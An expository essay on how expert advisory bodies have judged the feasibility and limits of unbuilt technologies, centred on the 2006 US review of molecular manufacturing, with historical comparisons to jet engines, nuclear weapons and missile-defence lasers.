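# How scientific advisory bodies have assessed speculative technologies, and lessons for AI

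## What scientific advisory bodies do when a technology's limits are unknown

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts whom a government formally asks to report what is known about a question. Most of these questions concern things that scientists can already measure, such as the safety of a vaccine or the size of a fish stock. But sometimes a government asks how powerful or dangerous a technology will become when it does not exist yet, or exists only in an early form. No experiment can answer that yet. The experts must still write a report, and officials will act on it even if the answer is that nobody knows.

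The US Congress asked the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US national academies, to review the federal nanotechnology programme and judge whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), kept to topics with "at least some reliable data". It concluded that assessing standards and guidelines for the more futuristic possibilities would be "premature and speculative at best". Instead of declining to assess, other bodies have commissioned numerical estimates, or described several possible futures and refused to say which was most likely.

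### The technologies

Molecular manufacturing is the proposal to build objects with programmed machines that place molecules one by one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Nobody has built such a machine, but advocates expect the technology to lead to cheap desktop factories and materials close to the limits of what chemistry allows.

Gain-of-function research, in the sense that worries governments, alters a pathogen or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, while critics fear accidents and misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires federal agencies to stop funding the forms that the government classes as dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology expects this to weaken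 the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. Most proposals involve spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth this way for a year or two at a time. No government has tried it at a scale that would change the climate.

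Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at least as capable as the best present systems. Unlike molecular manufacturing or solar geoengineering, AI is already in everyday use, but nobody knows how far or how fast later systems will surpass the present ones.

### The bodies and their procedures

An academy committee is a temporary group that a national academy assembles to write a single report. According to the US National Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff first agree with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, on a "statement of task" listing the exact questions for the study. A governing committee must approve the statement, and it occasionally rejects a study because the question seems badly framed. Once the task and budget are final, the sponsor has no further control. Staff then seek nominations widely, and the public can comment on the provisional list of members.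 Members serve unpaid and as individuals. The academies exclude people with a financial interest that the study could directly affect, except in rare cases, which they disclose. They expect members to have opinions and try to balance them. The committee gathers evidence mostly in public and deliberates in private, and any member may attach a dissent to the report.

Outside experts then comment on the draft without the committee knowing who they are. The committee must respond to the comments but need not agree with them, and one or two monitors decide whether the responses are good enough. Sponsors cannot suggest changes. For the nanotechnology review, the National Research Council appointed 23 committee members and thanked 12 reviewers, who did not see the final draft before its release.

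The National Academies ask reviewers to check that a report covers the whole statement of task without going beyond it, acknowledges gaps in the evidence, and admits where a conclusion rests mainly on value judgements or the committee's collective opinion. A committee may therefore offer a judgement where data are lacking, provided it labels the judgement as such. The rule about which studies to accept is stricter. Under *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the National Academies will not take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". Read literally, this would exclude much of what people would want to ask about an unbuilt machine, but the academies probably read it more loosely, since some evidence on related questions nearly always exists. Even so, the rule gives staff and sponsors a reason to reframe a question as one for which data exist.

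An intergovernmental panel answers to many governments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988 and which has 195 member governments. It works in cycles of five to seven years, with separate working groups for climate science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024). Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the governments decide whether to prepare the report and what it should cover. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected bureau of each working group picks the authors, considering their range of views and where they come from. The authors' main task is to synthesise existing, mostly peer-reviewed literature. They must identify conflicting views that have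 serious scientific support and give the arguments. Experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second.

The governments then "accept" the full chapters of the long report, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through the wording. They "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, which gives them a direct say in its phrasing. The arrangement suits a subject with thousands of published papers, but when only a few groups have studied a technology, the authors depend heavily on what those groups chose to look at.

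A standing government board already exists when a question about a technology's limits comes up. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that could do serious harm through accident or misuse. HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2016) was in force when the board completed its advice on gain-of-function research. Under it, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who all have security clearances and serve as individual experts, not as representatives. Officials from other departments may sit with them but cannot vote. A federal employee calls or approves each meeting, prepares its agenda and can adjourn it. The public may attend unless the secretary closes the session.

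Such a board can start work without a long search for members, and it can return to a subject as the science changes. It also depends on the government it advises, both for its agenda and for its existence. The April 2024 charter on NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lapses after two years unless the government renews it, and it provides for a fifth of one employee's time, down from one and a half employees in 2016. The same page lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The board's most recent assignment listed there is the hard task of finding ways to limit the risks from computational models in biology, including AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

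A hired contractor does a defined piece of analysis for a fee. In March 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded Gryphon Scientific, a policy-analysis group in Maryland, a $1.1 million contract to assess gain-of-function research. By December the group had produced 1,001 pages, as CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported. They covered accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published results, and the benefits of the work. A contractor can put paid analysts on calculations that a committee of part-time volunteers would struggle to finish. But the client defines the job, and a contractor is in a poor position to reply that the question has no answer.

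The gain-of-function assessment dealt with part of this problem by combining a board with a contractor. NSABB (2016) records that the board advised on the design of the assessment and that its May 2015 framework guided NIH in supervising the contractor. NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis. The board then drew on the results for its own advice, so the people who did the calculations did not also decide what the government should make of them.

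### Feasibility, ceiling, timing and harm

Reports on new technologies tend to mix four questions together. Feasibility is whether anyone can make the technology work. The ceiling is the most it could eventually do. Timing is when it will reach a given level of capability. Harm is the damage it could cause and how likely that damage is.

The experiments that started the gain-of-function dispute show that knowing something is feasible reveals little about its limits, timing or risk of accidents. Around 2011, teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that passed between ferrets through the air. This established that airborne spread was feasible, at least in ferrets. It did not establish how contagious and deadly such a virus could become in people, or when a less skilled laboratory could repeat the work. The experiments also did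 not measure the chance that an altered virus escapes in a given year, which depends on air filters, training and locks.

One can also hold a firm view on harm while doubting feasibility, for example by thinking that molecular manufacturing would be a catastrophe if it arrived but that it never will. The questions are logically linked, but mostly in one direction. Proof that a technology cannot work would also settle the questions of its ceiling, timing and direct harm, whereas a finding that it can work leaves them about as open as they were. A low ceiling also limits how much damage is possible.

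The questions also call for different expertise. Chemists may be good judges of whether a molecular machine violates any known principle but have no special skill in predicting when someone will build one, since that depends on money, politics and how many people try. This is one reason to be careful with the word "speculative" in an official report. A government could take it to mean that the technology probably will not work, that it is a long way off, or only that nobody has data.

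### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

"Risk" also needs care. In some disciplines it means the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. If a player must pay $60 whenever a fair die shows a six, the probability is 1/6 and the risk is $10 a roll. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure, as with the die, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He needed the distinction to explain profit. A business that knows the odds can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as an ordinary cost, so he argued that profit has to come from cases where nobody knows the odds.

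*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial Profit* explains Knight's "risk" as covering events whose probability distribution is "known or knowable." Uncertainty can gradually become risk as evidence accumulates, as with a new drug. Before the first trial, nobody knows the rate of its side effects, but pharmacologists agree on how to measure it and roughly on what to look for. Suppose 300 patients take the drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. Data from more patients would make the estimate more precise.

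A machine that has not been built has no accident record from which to estimate its risk. Engineers may also disagree about which physical effects will limit it, and so about which model to use as well as which numbers to put into it. Suppose one model gives a 1 in 10 chance of a serious accident and a rival model gives 1 in 10 million. An assessor who weights the two equally gets a combined risk of about 1 in 20, while one who gives the alarming model a weight of only 1% gets about 1 in 1,000. The result depends almost entirely on the weights, and no trial could supply them. There may also be outcomes that neither model includes.

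Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses a definition that goes back to 2003 work by Robert Lempert and colleagues. It covers the system and its boundaries, the outcomes of interest and their relative importance, and the probabilities of the uncertain inputs. The IPCC's definition likewise includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. By both definitions, two parties who agree on every fact could still face deep uncertainty because they value the outcomes differently. The IPCC also uses "risk" more broadly than Knight did. Its usage includes deep uncertainty and treats well-known probabilities as a special case, so a risk in an IPCC report may have no numerical probability attached.

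The usual way to advise a government is to agree on a best prediction and then choose the policy that fits it. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, argue that analysts have good reason to trust their predictions of technological and social change less than they used to. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports a further criticism, that the method rewards experts for appearing more confident than they are. The alternative is to test each policy against many plausible futures, prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them, and plan to revise it. US water managers have done this for the Colorado River, and the Dutch government for floods. These cases are encouraging, but rivers have long records from which to build the futures. With a technology that nobody has built, analysts have to invent most of the futures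 and cannot easily tell whether they have left out an important one.

The IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios refused to attach probabilities to its scenarios or name the likeliest, despite pressure to do so. It treated any such figure as misleading, partly because people respond to what they expect, and their response changes the outcome. The same applies to technology. A government that reads that a machine is feasible may fund it, ban it or race a rival to build it, and each choice would change how soon the machine arrives.

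## How the 2006 US review of molecular manufacturing judged its limits

Congress's question to the National Research Council about self-assembly replaced a more direct one. In 2003 a House committee approved a draft of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* that called for a "study on molecular manufacturing". Experts were to identify the main barriers and develop, "insofar as possible", a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If they thought it was, they also had to estimate when it might work on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. According to NIH, the House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19.

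The final law limited the study to "molecular self-assembly". A trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had complained about the original study to the staff of Senator John McCain. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image* (2004), the association's executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, said it wanted the government to focus on technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. He also doubted that anyone would learn much from a $5 million study, since it would only collect information about "things that haven't been done". Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the association's president dismissing "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

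In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as water does when it freezes into a snowflake, whereas molecular manufacturing needs a machine to place them. A 2004 essay in The New Atlantis argued that the new wording made the study useless, because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. A committee that read the law literally could have answered "yes" without further study.

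After a workshop in February 2005, the committee chose to broaden its review to include whether anyone could build complex, many-part systems with molecular precision, which was close to what the House had wanted to know. Both camps had some influence on the result. One committee member, Peter Diamandis, was also on the board of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded. The outside reviewers included George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had publicly doubted Drexler's ideas.

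### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* used the word "assembler" for a device that could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). A more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), described a desktop factory in which the smallest devices make tiny parts and larger devices join them together.

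According to Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that looked into the subject in 2015, *Nanosystems* also estimates the upper limits of the technology's performance. Each device would perform over a million operations a second, and a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A production system could double its own capital stock in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become more than 250 within a day, which explains why Drexler and others worried about cheap mass production of weapons.

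The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he argued that nanobots would never arrive. His two main objections concerned the "fingers" a machine would need to control a reaction. Many fingers would have to fit around a space about a nanometre wide, but they would be too fat because they are themselves made of atoms. They would also be sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

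The two men then argued in letters published in Chemical & Engineering News as Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that handle individual atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to each other and don't need to be handled separately. Enzymes and ribosomes (the molecular machines that make proteins in cells) also do precise chemistry without fingers.

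Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. He concluded that Drexler's factory either could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology" or needed undiscovered chemistry. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could replace a solvent, and exact positioning would keep apart molecules that might react wrongly. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but not the one wanted. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

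By this point the disagreement was narrower than Smalley's "never" suggests. He and Drexler mainly disagreed about how many reactions a machine could control by position alone, and how reliably. Experiments could settle that, but neither man had a list of tested reactions to show. If Smalley was right that only a few reactions could be controlled this way, a limited form of molecular manufacturing might still be feasible, but it would be far less capable than Drexler claimed. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both his letters.

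### Self-assembly and the error problem

In Chapter 5 of *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the National Research Council committee divided the question in the law into two parts, materials and devices. A lump of brass is a material, while a brass door set with a knob and latch is a device, because its parts have different functions. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as sensors for medical tests, so the committee judged self-assembly feasible for both.

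The review's outlook for complex objects was much less hopeful. In simple self-assembly, random thermal motion brings the parts together and nothing corrects mistakes. Cooling the mixture reduces errors but soon makes the process too slow. Using only a few very different kinds of part also helps, but limits what one can build. As the number of parts grows, so does the chance that at least one is wrong.

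The committee made this argument in words, but it can also be expressed numerically. Suppose each part has an independent probability p of being placed incorrectly, and a single error ruins the object. For an object with n parts, the yield, or share of objects without errors, is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the yield is 99.9% for 1,000 parts, about 37% for a million parts, and about 0.005%, or one object in 22,000, for ten million parts. At low error rates, the yield is close to e^(−np), so it depends on the expected number of errors, np. Keeping the same yield with ten times as many parts therefore requires a tenfold cut in the error rate.

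Factories and living cells avoid this problem by checking their work as they go. Suppose a manufacturer builds the ten-million-part object from 10,000 modules of 1,000 parts each. About one module in 1,000 contains an error. If the manufacturer detects and discards all the faulty modules, then joins the good ones with the same one-in-a-million error rate per join, the final yield is about 99%. Even if inspection misses one faulty module in every hundred, the yield is still about 90%.

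A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and at any plausible error rate some of them would be in the wrong place. A useful product of that size therefore has to keep working despite some faults. Drexler had planned for this with redundant parts, much as engineers do in other large systems.

The error argument is therefore a good one against simple self-assembly, but it does not show that molecular manufacturing would fail, since a programmed factory could inspect parts and discard defective ones. The committee understood this. It described error correction in engineering and biology, and said that its important task was to assess these more sophisticated processes. It also found no sharp line between these processes and self-assembly. For example, the roughly 55 proteins of a bacterial ribosome and some RNA will assemble themselves in a test tube, but in a cell other ribosomes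 must first make the proteins.

### What the committee made of molecular manufacturing

The committee judged the more ambitious processes by looking at progress in two existing fields. One was lithography, which chipmakers use to print circuits on silicon. The newest factories in 2006 could make wires 90 nanometres wide. In the laboratory, researchers had worked at a much smaller scale by coating silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removing chosen hydrogen atoms with an electrical current from a very sharp tip. In 2004 Australian scientists used this method to place single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal.

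The committee concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevented lithography at the scale of atoms, though it saw "a vast gulf" between these slow experiments and mass production. It calculated that if the smallest dimension in large-scale manufacturing kept halving every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. Eight halvings would reduce 90 nanometres to about 0.35, roughly the width of one or two atoms. The committee added that the real course would depend on many unpredictable things, including whether anyone invented new devices worth making that small, since silicon transistors stop working at such sizes.

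The other field was the engineering of biological molecules. Researchers had modified proteins to detect explosives. They had also built a tiny mechanical system with a protein motor that they could switch on and off with zinc. These results showed that biological machinery could do useful work outside a cell. But Smalley had never doubted that enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry, so the results did not settle the dispute with him.

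The committee then turned to Drexler's own proposal. To make large objects cheaply, a factory of this kind would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee noted that *Nanosystems* argues all three are achievable. The committee identified no mistake in the argument, but it did not report checking the calculations. It said that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do, but it cited no survey.

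The lack of experiments demonstrating the key ideas troubled the committee. Drexler's analysis relied on accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable, but how to make it remains an open question, because the tools for making it do not exist either. The committee placed the work outside both conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which mostly designs things that people can build soon.

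The committee suggested that the work might instead belong to a tradition of visionary engineering, and gave two examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets came 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit. The space elevator, a cable running from the ground into space, would need a material that does not exist. Together, the examples suggest that sound physics on paper can precede a real technology by decades or lead nowhere, but they don't help in deciding which of the two molecular manufacturing resembles.

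The committee concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also found that the complexity and perfection of their products, and the best line of research, could not be reliably predicted. It advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that connect with the theory and "guide long-term vision".

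### Unknown, unlikely and impossible

The National Research Council committee judged both the feasibility and the upper limits of molecular manufacturing to be "unknown", meaning that it was not willing to give a probability. In its summary, it used "unlikely", meaning a low probability, for the idea that simple self-assembly could produce complex objects in large quantities. It never called molecular manufacturing impossible, which would have meant that the technology conflicts with something we know about nature, so that more money and time would not help.

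A government should respond differently to each of these verdicts. If the machine is impossible, the government can reasonably ignore its dangers. If the machine is merely unlikely, the government has to weigh the low probability against how bad the consequences could be. If the answer is unknown, it can pay for experiments that might reduce the uncertainty, as the committee recommended.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing were fairly pleased with the review. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* described the outcome as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". Drexler's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010) called the review the most credible study of the subject so far. He admitted that the review's tone was sceptical and that a quick reader might take it for a rejection, but on his closer reading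 the committee had identified work still to be done and no errors. He concluded that people must now regard the technology's promise as credible.

The committee found no errors, but this is weaker support for molecular manufacturing than it sounds. The committee spent only about four pages on the subject in a report mostly about other things, and such a short examination could easily miss a flaw in a long technical book. Its statement that nobody could predict the performance of molecular manufacturing systems also applies to Drexler's predictions. A sceptic could fairly say that after 25 years of theory, the committee still could not find the demonstrations it wanted. Open Philanthropy read the report as inconclusive on feasibility, which seems the most accurate summary.

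The report gave officials little guidance on what to watch for. The committee named the three properties that matter, but didn't say what level of any of them would count as a warning or a breakthrough. It called for "proof-of-principle" studies without describing one. It could have said, for example, that a machine placing 1,000 reactive molecules in a row without an error would justify revisiting the question, and that failure to control more than a handful of reactions after ten years of funded effort would support Smalley's position.

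The committee also did not give a date. This was reasonable, because the House had wanted a timeframe only if the experts found the technology feasible. The 40-year figure for lithography described what would happen if a trend continued, with no estimate of how likely that was. Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* reports that David Berube, a speaker at the 2005 workshop, thought molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away.

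The committee did less to assess harm. According to the National Research Council's *Statement of Task*, Congress had listed self-replicating machines and their release into the environment among the subjects for a separate study of responsible development. The committee set the more futuristic topics aside and wrote that it would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". But nobody can tell whether a machine's risks are real while its feasibility is unknown. The committee could have given conditional findings here too, by describing what a factory with Drexler's stated performance would allow a hostile state to do, without judging whether anyone could build one.

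### The British report of 2004

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had covered some of the same ground two years earlier in a report on nanotechnology for the British government, and they were more dismissive. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, they said they had found "no evidence of the possibility" of molecular machines of this kind in peer-reviewed journals, and that neither mainstream scientists nor industry showed any interest in developing them.

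This comes close to treating a lack of evidence for an idea as evidence against it. Scientists may ignore an idea because they have good reason to think it will fail, because nobody funds it, or because working on it could damage their reputation. The statement about the literature is also disputable. Drexler's 1981 paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so the claim holds only if a theoretical argument does not count as evidence of possibility.

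The British treatment was also brief, and Open Philanthropy found only two pages on the subject. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of Whitesides, who later reviewed the American report. They seemed to be about the older idea of tiny mobile assemblers, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a factory with fixed machinery. Both reports responded to the same lack of experiments. An official who read the British one would probably have dropped the subject, while the American one at least gave a reason to fund experiments.

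### What followed

Little of this reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which prepares briefings for members, described the review at length. It reported, in its account of Chapter 5, that self-assembly was feasible for simple products but unlikely to work for complex ones. It left out the review's wider verdict and its advice to fund demonstrations. A member who relied on this briefing could easily have taken "unlikely" as the answer to the House's original question.

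The committee was partly to blame. Its report made six formal recommendations, on matters such as budgets, education and safety research, but none concerned molecular manufacturing. The advice to fund demonstrations came in the last sentence of the last chapter, and in milder form at the end of the summary. In April 2008 the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel, which advised the president, published recommendations for the federal programme that did not mention molecular manufacturing either. Drexler complained in 2010 that he had seen no federal document that acknowledged the committee's conclusions. The panel's report came closest, but he said it had edited a quotation so that it seemed to be about self-assembly. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* for the next academy review emphasised commercialisation and the programme's strategy.

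Outside this process, the Battelle Memorial Institute, which manages several US national laboratories, took up the advice and led a *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*. Drexler was the roadmap's lead technical consultant, so its support for the goal was not independent. It recommended experimental work on large self-assembling molecular structures, partly to build better tools. Biologists were already moving in this direction. In 2006, a paper in *Nature* introduced DNA origami, a way of folding DNA into designed shapes containing millions of atoms. But programmes in biology and medicine, which had other goals, paid for most such work.

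Some government interest in molecular manufacturing remained. In August 2015 the US Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing, the name that Drexler and others by then preferred. Drexler (2015) argued there, in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, that programmable positioning would let researchers run experiments faster and handle a growing range of chemistries. That year's federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing, only relevant work with shorter-term aims.

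Open Philanthropy also interviewed five people who knew the field, including Drexler, one of his co-authors, and one of Open Philanthropy's own advisers. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they were too few, and too close to the subject, to represent scientific opinion. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials, similar to Smalley's short list. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility and methods, while another physicist, Richard Jones, thought the main reason was that the science is hard. If Jones is right, results would have come slowly even if the government had followed the committee's advice. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Nobody spent that money, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

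In 2016, three chemists won the Nobel Prize for molecular machines, including tiny motors. Contrary Research, an investor's research group, notes that chemists still make such machines piecemeal rather than by placing atoms one by one. It also quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that the field was still "in the process of building tools".

The clearest progress has been in placing atoms on silicon, the technique that the committee described in 2006. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor with 11 qubits, or basic units of quantum information, made by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon this way. Wires in mass-produced chips have not narrowed as fast as the committee's extrapolation, which would imply widths of less than 6 nanometres by 2026. The narrowest are still roughly 10 nanometres wide or more, despite trade names such as "2-nanometre".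 Nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular factory, so the error rates, speeds and efficiencies that the committee declined to predict still cannot be measured.

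## How earlier official forecasts of technical feasibility turned out

The National Research Council made no prediction about molecular manufacturing. Whether that was wise depends partly on how accurate such predictions usually are. In a handful of earlier cases, an official body or learned society judged a technology at an early stage, and enough time has passed to compare its judgment with what happened.

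### Gas turbines for ships and aircraft

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a wheel. In 1938 a naval officer sent the US Navy an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines for locomotives and power stations, and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such engines could drive ships. After nearly two years, an academy committee recommended a naval gas-turbine programme. This was good advice, since many warships now run on gas turbines.

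The committee was wrong to dismiss gas turbines for aeroplanes. In 1940 it wrote that the engine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes", mainly because of its weight (quoted in SoftInWay's *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion*, 2015). It estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 1.1 for the piston engines then in use.

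A German turbojet aircraft, the Heinkel 178, had already flown on 27 August 1939. Its engine weighed roughly 800 pounds. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter in a history of the US government's Langley aeronautics laboratory, gives its thrust as about 1,100 pounds. At 375 miles an hour, a pound of thrust equals one horsepower, so an engine like this would weigh less than a pound per horsepower. Germany kept the flight secret, and Langley's engineers did not learn of it until 1944.

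The weight estimate repeated an older mistake, so secrecy does not explain it. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards found "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would ever be useful, even to the military. He calculated that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine at 250 miles an hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering. He also assumed that an aircraft turbine would be as heavy as the industrial turbines used at blast furnaces. *Exploring Unknown Technology* criticizes his assumptions but not the analysis he based on them. Langley's researchers accepted his conclusion for years before one of them began, in 1939, to rework the problem for aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour.

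By then the government was planning a large engine laboratory in Cleveland, designed around piston engines. Most of the laboratory's facilities were obsolete by the end of the war (NASA, 2023), and the first engine to run in its new high-altitude wind tunnel was a turbojet. In August 1947 the National Bureau of Standards, where Buckingham had worked, counted turbojets among engines that were "now practical power plants" (*Gas Turbines and Jet Propulsion*, 1947).

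### The atomic bomb

The British and American scientists who assessed the atomic bomb in 1941 also had no working example, but they did much better. They wanted to know whether uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nobody had yet produced any nuclear chain reaction or separated more than a trace of uranium-235.

The MAUD Committee (1941), which reported to the British cabinet, concluded that an atomic bomb was practicable. It set out the evidence on the chain reaction and estimated the bomb's size, damage and cost. It calculated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and judged that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

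A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported three times that year, in May, July and November. At first it was more interested in uses other than bombs. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* ranked radioactive material for scattering over enemy territory first, as perhaps the quickest military application, though not before 1943. Power for submarines and other ships came second, and bombs, which the committee did not expect before 1945, came last.

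By November, progress in separating uranium had persuaded the Academy Committee on Uranium (1941) that explosive fission might dominate warfare within a few years. It now judged that a bomb would work if enough uranium-235, which it estimated at 2 to 100 kilograms, came together quickly. It expected significant numbers of bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

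The United States destroyed Hiroshima three years and nine months later, with a bomb containing about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The American forecast was right about both the date and the mass, though its fiftyfold range for the mass made that part easy to get right. The British committee was right that the bomb would work, but its date was more than a year and a half too early and it underestimated the amount of uranium. It also estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the time, while the whole American project cost about $2 billion.

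Both committees could judge feasibility well because it depended on a few quantities, such as how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which physicists could measure in a laboratory without building a bomb. They had no comparable way to estimate the cost of a new industry. Knowing the physics was also not enough to predict which application would matter, and no army has ever used the radioactive weapon at the top of the May list.

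### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The theory was very uncertain, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) thought only a full test would show whether a design worked.

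In 1949, the General Advisory Committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission did not give a probability for any particular hydrogen bomb design, but it believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States set off its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. A version that an aircraft could carry followed in 1954, within the committee's five-year forecast. The design the committee had in mind never worked, but Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a different one in 1951. The forecast held up because the committee had estimated the chance that a development effort would succeed, whatever design it used.

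The committee also correctly predicted that only the difficulty of delivery would limit the size of a hydrogen bomb's explosion. It reasoned that once designers solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding cheap deuterium. This argument did not depend on knowing how to ignite the fuel. The 1952 device released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT, and a Soviet bomb in 1961 released as much as about 50 million.

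None of the members wanted an all-out programme. Six thought that the bomb should never be built, and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". Critics later accused the committee, and Oppenheimer in particular, of understating the bomb's technical prospects. The five-year estimate is hard to reconcile with that charge, but the six also wrote in a separate annex that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". The two statements are consistent, but an official who read only the annex would have thought the odds were worse. The six also wrote that it was far from certain that the Russians would have such a weapon within a decade, but the Russians tested one in 1955.

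A single success says little about whether "better than even" was the right figure, since 95% would have looked just as good.

### Beam weapons against missiles

In 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Physicists disagreed sharply about whether lasers and particle beams could do this, so their professional society organised a study. The study group included researchers from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

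The American Physical Society's 1987 report *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* compared what each type of device had achieved with what a missile defence would need.

| Type of laser | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride (chemical) | over 200 kilowatts | at least 100 times |
| Atomic iodine (chemical) | 5 kilowatts | at least 100,000 times |
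| Excimer (pulsed ultraviolet) | about 10 kilojoules a pulse | at least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of one micrometre | about 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |

Aiming, tracking and power supply in space needed similar advances, and all the parts had to improve together. The group found "insufficient information to decide" whether this was achievable. It estimated that an informed decision would need a decade or more of intensive research, even in the best circumstances.

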